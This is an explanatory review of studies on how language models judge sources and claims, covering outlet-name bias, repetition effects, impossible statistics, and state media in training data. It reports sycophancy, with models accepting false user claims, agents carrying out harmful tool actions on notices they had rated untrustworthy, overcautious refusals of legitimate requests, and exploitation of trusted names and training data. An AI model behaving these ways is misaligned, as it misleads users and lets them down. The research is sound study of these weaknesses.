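Real outlets have reputations that a model may have learned in training. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether these affect which articles a model cites. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024, using AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of American media. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Five models answered a question about the event and cited the articles they had used. The measure was

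citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

All five models cited left-leaning outlets more often, with scores from 5.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o scored 9.2 percent, which means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning outlet. Six conventional search algorithms, which rank documents by how well they match a query, showed little or no such preference.

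Dai and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the articles or to the outlets' names by removing the names and, in a separate test, swapping them. Removing the names greatly reduced the preference, leaving a slight one for the left-leaning articles. Swapping them reduced it by about the same amount again, so the models now mostly preferred the right-leaning articles, which carried left-leaning names. This is what one would expect if the text and the name had separate effects, and the name's effect favored whichever article carried the left-leaning name.

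The models were very unlikely to have been following the politics of the text, because they had trouble detecting it. They identified political leaning correctly 54 to 64 percent of the time from an article alone, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and 81 to almost 100 percent of the time from the outlet's name alone.

Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 12 models and 3,855 news events, also from AllSides. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names changed which articles they chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

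Neither study measured whether the articles were accurate, so neither shows that the models chose worse information. A model that had learned which outlets are more reliable would also change its choices when the names changed. But both studies show that an outlet's name can lead a model to choose an article regardless of the article's content. Anyone who can publish under a trusted name, or imitate one, could exploit this.

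Models do not always recognise a source under another name, though. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time when shown its name, but only 53 percent when shown its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit such gaps.

The models' source preferences depended on a journal's relevance to the subject as well as its prestige. When choosing health papers, the models picked those attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for computer vision papers.

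It is not clear where these preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. However, the counts do not distinguish praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from what the text said about them.

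In nearly all of Dai and colleagues' tests, telling a model to keep its citations unbiased strengthened its preference for left-leaning outlets, even when it first had to analyse each article for political bias. Khan and colleagues found that a similar instruction did little and sometimes made the preference stronger. More concrete instructions worked better in a separate task, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. Telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price increased how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48 to 70 percent of cases. "Be unbiased" is harder to act on because it does not tell the model what to do differently.

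### Newer models choosing from live search results

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but newer ones have source preferences too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

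Each model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas, and the models largely agreed on which ones. All 12 favoured Walmart, for example, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences. This fits the two news studies, where larger models tended to have stronger preferences.

Song and colleagues also paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at the cases in which the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. When the better item came from the favoured website, the agent chose the worse one 2 percent of the time. For pairs of websites the model neither favoured nor avoided, the figure was 19 percent.

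Those percentages may exaggerate the influence of the names. An item can be attractive for reasons other than the listed requirements, and a website with many such items would rank as favoured and win more comparisons regardless of its name. Song and colleagues therefore changed the website's name but kept the item's title and description the same. In every model and all three areas, agents selected the same items more often under a favoured name.

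The preference weakened when the researchers supplied information missing from the search results. This suggests that agents partly use a website's name to make up for information they lack, which is a sensible use of reputation as long as they rely on better evidence when they have it. These agents were choosing hotels and products rather than deciding what is true, but the same habit would matter when a search result shows only a headline and a short extract.

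### The illusory truth effect in models

The studies discussed so far made models choose between competing documents. Other researchers have tested models for the illusory truth effect, much as psychologists test people for it.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 1,000 people and ran it 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They wrote 100 statements, such as the claim that the Philippines has a three-chamber legislature. Participants first rated some statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set that included some of the same statements. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed its earlier ratings.

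The researchers described the effect of earlier exposure on a scale from 1 to 6 with the formula

new rating = old rating + offset + tilt × (old rating − 3.5)

where the old rating is the average for the statement when participants had not seen it before. The offset is the boost for a statement in the middle of the scale, and a negative tilt means that statements which already seemed true gained less. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 and −0.18. A doubtful statement with an old rating of 2 would therefore gain about 0.5 points among people and 0.8 in GPT-3. One with a rating of 5 would gain almost nothing among people and about 0.3 in GPT-3.

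Earlier exposure did not significantly raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness in either group. The effect also disappeared if the participant had rated the statement for truth the first time. GPT-3 thus reproduced the human pattern in some detail. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model.

Newer models differ in how repetition affects their ratings. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user and used the same 100 statements as posts. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts, and one post appeared in every feed. It then rated the repeated post and three new statements from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones. Only GPT-5-nano's differences for truth and importance are within the range of chance.

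| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose by about as much, but its importance ratings rose even more. The researchers attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, a general tendency to rate familiar things higher. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

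The distinction between Gemma and Qwen matters less to someone worried about misinformation than to a psychologist. Both models rated a statement as truer by about one point after seeing it in five feeds, so they would equally mislead a reader who asks whether it is true.

The design compares five appearances of a statement with none, so it does not show how much of the rise came from repetition rather than from seeing the statement once. A first appearance may be legitimate evidence, because it shows that somebody was willing to post the claim. Differences between the surrounding feeds also accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements.

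Schuster and colleagues also tested three of these models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in their experiment, where every model favoured the repeated answer. Llama's truth effect here is tiny, which shows that repetition can sway a model in one task and barely affect it in another. Two differences between the tasks probably matter. First, a model choosing between two equally plausible dates has little to go on except the cues, whereas it knows something about the subject of many of the statements in the feeds. Second, a model that tends to copy text that appears often in its prompt can do so when the answer is one of two dates, but not when it has to give a number from 1 to 7.

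### Users who repeat a false claim

Repetition can also come from the user. University of Arizona News (2026) reports that researchers there repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to end up affirming the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement within one conversation.

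On a second attempt, four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their errors, which suggests that at least some of the errors did not come from ignorance. All the models are old by current standards, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes models as particularly vulnerable in conversations with several turns, where misleading material accumulates.

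When a user keeps repeating a claim, the claim appears more often in the prompt, and the model also comes under growing pressure to agree with the user. Models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A model could give in for that reason even if the number of repetitions had no effect. The Arizona team measured persuadability separately, with increasingly argumentative prompts, and found that DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuadable. But this was mostly because its answers were often sarcastic, and the researchers could not reliably tell what those answers meant.

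Deference can mislead a model without any repetition. In an article for Stuff (2026), another group of researchers describe asking models to produce true and false statements about a film or book, then to check those statements in a separate conversation. The researchers then brought up a false statement as if it were true, for example by saying they loved a scene that does not exist. After one such remark, models often accepted claims they had previously identified as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes some answers that went further and placed accurate historical details about Hitler in invented film scenes.

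Conversely, deference to the user cannot explain the main result of Schuster and colleagues, because the user in their experiment took no side and the repeated table came from a stranger. Either repetition or deference can therefore mislead a model without the other.

Schuster and colleagues also ran a small test relevant to deference, labelling one of two conflicting tables "User" and the other "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's answer and larger ones the user's, except in the Gemma family, where every model chose the user's. The label alone influenced the choice, without anyone in the conversation insisting on an answer.

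In a long conversation, a model's tendency to agree with the user and its tendency to favor repeated claims can reinforce each other. If the model agrees with a user's false claim once, its reply becomes part of the prompt for the next turn and adds another copy of the claim. To measure the two weaknesses separately, researchers could compare a user who states a claim once and insists on it with a user who takes no position but pastes in the same document five times.

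## Whether models check a claim or only its credible appearance

Most experiments on conflicting documents used claims that a model could not check, such as an invented person's date of birth. But many real claims contain something a careful reader can check, such as whether a study is large enough to give the precision its author reports. A model that tracks truth should use such evidence even when several sources compete, because a chatbot with web search usually finds claims among competing sources.

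*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early study of what sways a model. The researchers collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages arguing for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no" and asked it to choose. They then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made them more likely to persuade the model.

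Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone did not make a paragraph more persuasive to the models, and sometimes made it less so. Paragraphs became more persuasive when they looked more relevant, even if the only change was an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question. When the models were asked to rate how convincing a single paragraph was, their ratings barely matched how often it won.

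These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4 and Llama 2. The questions also had no agreed answers, so Wan and colleagues could not tell whether a model had chosen the better evidence. Testing this requires two versions of a claim that look alike, only one of which can be right.

### Four sources in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote such pairs for *Trust, but Don't Verify*. A model plays an assistant in a workplace messaging thread where four sources give conflicting figures: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party such as a customer. The model then gives its own best estimate. In the venture capital threads, the figure is the share of customers a company keeps; in the marketing threads, it is the revenue from each dollar of advertising; and in the public health threads, it is the share of a county's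 residents who have a disease.

The experiment compares six versions of the analyst's message:

- a bare figure
- a figure with a suitable method
- a figure with a suitable method and valid statistics
- a figure with the same suitable method and impossible statistics
- a figure with technical jargon from an unsuitable method
- a figure with the same jargon and some accompanying statistics

In venture capital, the analyst reports that a company keeps 75 percent of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts. The valid version gives a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 72 to 78 percent. The impossible version gives 74.97 to 75.03 percent. A reader can check this from the sample size:

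standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

The interval should extend about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 73.3 to 76.7 percent. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 Think. They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

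index = (model's estimate − average of other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of other sources)

An index of 0 means the model matched the other sources' average, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. Suppose the analyst in a public health thread puts the disease rate at 10.5 percent, while the others say 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8 percent, an average of 2.77. If the model answers 8.5 percent, the index is (8.5 − 2.77) / (10.5 − 2.77), or 0.74, which means the model moved about three quarters of the way from that average to the analyst's figure.

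### How much impossible statistics added

When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a bare figure had little influence on the models. Describing a suitable method moved them a long way towards the analyst's figure, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much movement as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that they should have added none, because an impossible statistic is no better than no statistic.

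Technical language did not always persuade the models. An analyst who used jargon from an unsuitable method had hardly more influence than one who gave only a figure. The models therefore seem to assess whether a method fits the question, which is part of evaluating content.

Sources' motives had little effect on the models, however. Disclosing that sources had a stake in the outcome changed the index by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for adding a suitable method and valid statistics. Some disclosures were easy to miss, such as a remark that a customer "came in on the B", meaning it had invested in the company.

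Pradhan and Goley also tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. The table gives percentages averaged across the six models. The last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, where an equal share would be 25 percent.

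| Field | Reviews naming the flaw | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | 99 | 42 | 60 | 47 |
| Marketing | 8 | 64 | 77 | 79 |
| Public health | 78 | 65 | 74 | 79 |

These shares include threads where other sources agreed with the analyst, so they can't be compared directly with the 74 percent figure. But they differ greatly between fields, which the 74 percent figure doesn't show.

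In venture capital, where the flaw was easiest to see, some models did use their ability to see it. Impossible statistics added less than a third as much influence as valid ones. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave them almost no weight, as Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader would. When asked in a separate test which source was the most credible, Opus chose the analyst 94 percent of the time when the message described only a method, but 52 percent when it added the impossible interval.

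In marketing, the models mostly failed to recognise the flaw. The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the campaign had no effect. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven. A permutation test compares the actual split with all the others, so its p-value cannot be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

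But the analyst never claims to have used a permutation test. The message also gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3 dollars of revenue per dollar spent. A standard test, based on that interval, of whether the campaign did better than break even would give a p-value far smaller than 0.00003. So a model that accepted the number had not clearly made a mistake.

The public health example gives the best evidence that models can recognise a flaw and still not take it into account. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 for a disease model based partly on wastewater samples, but such data are too noisy to support a correlation above about 0.75. Five of the six models named this problem in at least 75 percent of their reviews, though GPT-5.4 did so in only 20 percent. Yet in the threads, the analyst had more influence when reporting 0.97 than when reporting a realistic 0.71, presumably because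 a higher correlation normally means a better model.

### Doubts that did not change the estimate

Researchers could read the reasoning of five of the models. In venture capital, this reasoning included doubts about the impossible statistics in 12 to 29 percent of trials, compared with at most about 6 percent in the other two fields. In the venture capital trials with such doubts, the models still endorsed the analyst roughly half to three quarters of the time.

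An automated judge made these counts, and they are approximate. A person who read 100 of the same reasoning texts saw a doubt in 24 of them. The judge missed 11 of those 24 and reported doubts in 8 texts where the person saw none.

In one public health trial, Opus 4.5 noted that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", meaning the disease model might fit its own data too closely to be useful on other data. It then cited the same correlation as a strength and gave an estimate of 8.5 percent, with an index of 0.74. In a venture capital trial, OLMo suspected p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the most impressive one) but adopted the analyst's figure in full.

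Trusting the analyst despite a doubt can be reasonable. If somebody merely miscopied the interval, a suitable analysis of 2,400 accounts may still be the best evidence in the thread. Treating the suspicious number as a reason to trust the analyst more is much harder to defend.

### What the activations contain

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo as the models read the threads. One probe learned to distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, and another learned to distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. The researchers trained each probe on one field and tested it on another.

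The probe for methodological style transferred well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. The probe for valid numbers stayed near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56. Length and jargon do not fully explain the style probe's performance. In OLMo, it still scored 0.79 after the researchers removed information about length from the activations. A classifier given only the density of technical terms scored 0.33, because the better methods used less jargon in two fields and more in the third.

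Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models represent numeric validity when they read a claim alone, but that this signal disappears when they combine sources. The evidence for the first part is weak. Probes on isolated messages scored 0.87 and 0.88, but under this scoring a probe that ranks the messages exactly backwards also counts as successful. Without that allowance, the averages are 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

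The valid and impossible messages also differ by only a few characters, so each kind probably forms a tight cluster in activation space. Almost any direction would then separate the two clusters, with either one scoring higher. There may be no general signal of impossibility, because an impossibly narrow interval, small p-value and high correlation each take a different calculation to detect.

Some information about the flaw did remain in the full threads. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on venture capital alone, it detected the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly, though it may have relied only on the digits.

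A further experiment tested how the analyst's wording affects the estimate. The researchers added noise to the activations for the tokens describing the method and statistics, then restored the originals one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. In Qwen, the estimate returned in nearly the same pattern across layers whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The wording had a strong effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, so a polished false claim has the most influence when no other source supports it.

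Next-word training may explain why models learn to recognise good methods but not inconsistent statistics. Pradhan and Goley point out that published statistics are almost always internally consistent, so checking them rarely helps a model predict text. Similarly, inferring truth helped the toy model little when nearly all its examples were true.

Later training did little to change this in OLMo. Valid statistics raised the index by 0.02 more than impossible ones did after the first stage of fine-tuning, and by 0.06 more at the end of training. Over the same period, the gap between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61.

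### Telling models what to check

Combining four estimates is a different task from reviewing a claim, so the models may have ignored the flaws because nobody told them to check for any. Pradhan and Goley tested this by adding instructions to the threads. Telling the models to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. Telling them to verify that the numbers were consistent made Opus more selective, but it lowered most of the other models' trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts.

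The most detailed instruction was a checklist of the exact kinds of flaw in the experiment. It told the models to compare precision with sample size, look for correlations above known limits, and check that the method suited the study. The table shows the Source Preference Index before and after the researchers added the checklist.

| Model | Impossible, before | Impossible, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
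|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The checklist made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trust impossible statistics much less, but it also made them trust valid ones less. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. Their results support a milder conclusion, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. In Opus it grew from 0.01 to 0.22. GPT-5.4's trust in valid statistics hardly fell, while its trust in impossible ones fell a lot.

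The models can therefore apply some of their statistical knowledge while combining sources, though they then handle good evidence less well. But whoever wrote the checklist had to know in advance what would be wrong, and a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know that.

### Naming the better source and acting on it

A similar gap appears when the evidence is the type of source. *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy) uses documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Another language model wrote them in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Each document carries a matching web address or the label "unknown". The prompt tells the model being tested to evaluate its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

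In the first task, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer to a question, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. Most models repeated the document's answer more than 90 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so between 37 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the source. The rules allowed only a bare answer or "I don't know", so a model could not give the answer with a warning about its source, as a sensible person might.

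The second task adds a reliable document with a different answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did clearly better here. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini failed to give the reliable document's answer in 1 to 8 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 34 percent for GPT-4o.

In the third task, the model writes a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. Reasoning helped less consistently here. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, but o3, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, did worse than GPT-4o in nearly every comparison. Every model frequently included claims from Reddit.

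When asked, all the models could identify which sources were more trustworthy. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

A model can fail the test through excessive caution rather than by accepting a bad source's claim. In a version with real news articles, the researchers inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the answer from Reuters 24 percent of the time, but it answered "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, so excessive caution explains most of its failures. When asked to elaborate, it usually identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

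The models in *The SMeL Test* date from early 2025 or before, but the gap between judging and acting persists. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices about matters such as payments and schedule changes. The models first rated each notice's credibility, and then a user asked them to act on it using simulated tools. They carried out the harmful action for 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest model in the study, had the lowest rate.

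Some of this is probably obedience rather than trust in the notice, because the user had asked for the action. Asking for a rating also made the models safer. Without the rating, Gemini's rate of harmful actions across all the false notices rose from 29 to 48 percent. A general warning reduced the rate from 29 to 7 percent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests Gemini completed from 89 to 48 percent. Like the statistical checklist, the warning increased suspicion of genuine information as well as false information.

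### Judging claims and judging sources

A model can improve at judging claims without improving at judging sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a named news outlet had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

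A model with good judgment should change its answer more when the new figure is closer to the truth than its first answer was. The researchers measured this as

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |new figure − truth|

A claim's improvement is how much closer it is to the truth than the model's first answer. If the truth is 60 and the model first answers 20, a claim of 30 has an improvement of 10, and a claim of 120 has an improvement of −20. The correlation between improvement and how far the model changed its answer ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also kept 92 percent of its correct answers when told something false, compared with 58 percent for GPT-3.5.

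Newer and larger models were generally better on both measures, but they were no better at favouring reliable outlets. In matched comparisons, every model changed its answer more for the more reliable outlet 51 or 52 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. An outlet's popularity affected the models slightly more than its reliability did.

Part of the problem is that models do not fully use what they know about outlets. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate an outlet before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with published reliability scores. The changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with those ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores.

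### Results that no source had stated

Mathematics provides the best argument that models do more than repeat credible sources. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*: for any fixed ε above zero, there are fewer than n^(1+ε) such pairs once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

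The model's training data could not have contained this result, because nobody had found it. A system that only favoured frequent or well-sourced claims would have had no reason to reject the conjecture. The model learned its mathematics from other people's writing, but it combined what it had learned into a new conclusion. Opus 4.5 did something similar on a much smaller scale when it reviewed the analyst's impossible interval. It calculated the standard error from the sample size and rejected the interval, although no source had disputed it.

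Training can also reward this ability directly. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how common or well presented it is.

### Why this does not carry over to reported facts

A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, so a reader who can follow each step does not need to know who wrote it or how many people repeated it. But if one report puts attendance at a meeting at 300 and another puts it at 500, reasoning about the numbers alone cannot show which is right. The evidence is in how each report came about, including who counted, who copied whom, and who wanted the number to be higher.

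Reported claims often contain something to check, but passing a check is much weaker evidence than it is in mathematics. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that all true reports and 70 percent of false ones would pass a check of their arithmetic. Passing then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and raises the probability to only 59 percent. If a proof checker accepted every valid proof and one in a million invalid ones, passing would multiply the odds that a proof is valid by a million.

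The valid statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment illustrate the same limit. An analyst who invented the whole study could just as easily have reported an interval of 72 to 78 percent, which would pass the calculation that exposes the narrower one. Checking the numbers therefore catches fabrication only when the analyst was careless enough to report numbers that don't agree.

For most reported facts, a model therefore has to look for independent corroboration. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models do this when they can search freely. They built four artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events. In half the trials, they placed one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. Several other articles supported the truth, while the false article's invented studies and statistics usually appeared nowhere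 else.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent with one false article at the top of its search results, even though the true claim was repeated more often. It could have kept searching and reading, but the models in the study rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. Models often need to reason to compare sources, but the ability to reason does not help if they stop at the first plausible answer.

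## How state-controlled media reaches models through training data

A government that controls its country's media can have many newspapers publish the same article. The copies add no evidence, though they may look like independent corroboration. They all end up on the web, where AI developers collect training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed this route in six studies, from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots.

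The researchers focused on what they call state-coordinated media, which is text that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had identified as following a central government script, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping.

### From newspapers to training data

In Study 1, the researchers searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open web-text training dataset with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two assistants read pairs just above this threshold and judged that 86 and 95 percent of them, respectively, involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a common source.

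About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. The rate for football and the weather was close to the overall rate. Matches with Chinese Wikipedia were about 12 times rarer. The article also gives a ratio of 41, but this counts only pages hosted by Wikipedia, not copies elsewhere.

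Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching documents shared passages with the state's articles rather than reprinting them whole, which Waight and colleagues think is mainly because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who excluded official websites would therefore keep most of this text.

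Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so Study 2 tested what the models had memorised. The researchers chose about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

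The models had probably trained on this official language, rather than guessing the endings because it is formulaic. The state phrases should have been harder to guess than the ordinary ones, because only about 6 percent of them had a single ending in CulturaX, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary phrases. This does not show that training on official language changed the models' opinions.

### Adding state media to a model's training

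Study 3 is the only one of the six that tested whether training on state media changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate copies, each on one of three sets of Chinese text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length. The third was other web pages, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra pretraining.

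After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave a more favourable answer nearly 80 percent of the time. Each example was limited to 512 tokens, so the total was at most 3.3 million, similar to the amount that made models believe a false claim in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The other two sets of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news called China a democracy.

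The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, so even a slight change in tone in most answers could produce it. The effect was largest in Chinese. Among the other languages tested, it carried over most strongly to Japanese, probably because the two languages share many characters and therefore tokens.

One of the journal's referees objected that commercial models train on far more varied data, where state propaganda is a small part and appears alongside neutral and critical text. The experiment also added the state's text last, when it probably has more influence. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect was weaker when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so later training in the same language may reduce the effect.

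The experiment may understate the state's influence in one respect. It only added favourable text, whereas a government can also censor criticism, leaving a model trained on the remaining text with no evidence of the censorship.

### Asking the same question in two languages

A model draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so state media should have more influence on those answers, even though the facts about China are the same in any language. In Study 4, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into a single language, and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent on questions about other countries.

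A test with a larger set of questions used language models as judges. The answer to the question in Chinese was more favourable to China 69 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Several models also gave answers more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese.

Study 5 found the same pattern using 822 users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers estimate that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in that collection began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of these, nearly half of the users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, so a slant could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

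Studies 4 and 5 show that changing the language changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. Chinese writers may be more favourable to their country for other reasons, and in Study 3 even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favourable to China. Developers may also fine-tune their models more thoroughly in English. Or a model may use the language of a question as a cue to what the user wants to hear.

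### Comparing 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the difference between languages, the difference should be larger where the press is less free. Study 6 tested this in 37 countries, not including China. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language, which limits the influence of other countries' media. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

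The less free a country's press, the more often models answered questions about that country more favourably in its own language than in English. In countries with the freest press, such as Denmark and Finland, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the national language, so national pride alone doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and it mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country.

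This is still a correlation, and only ten of the countries fall in the two least free categories. Countries with a controlled press may also differ from others in wealth, in how much people publish online, and in how carefully developers test models in their languages. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the Claude models avoid judging politicians.

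### A favourable answer is not necessarily false

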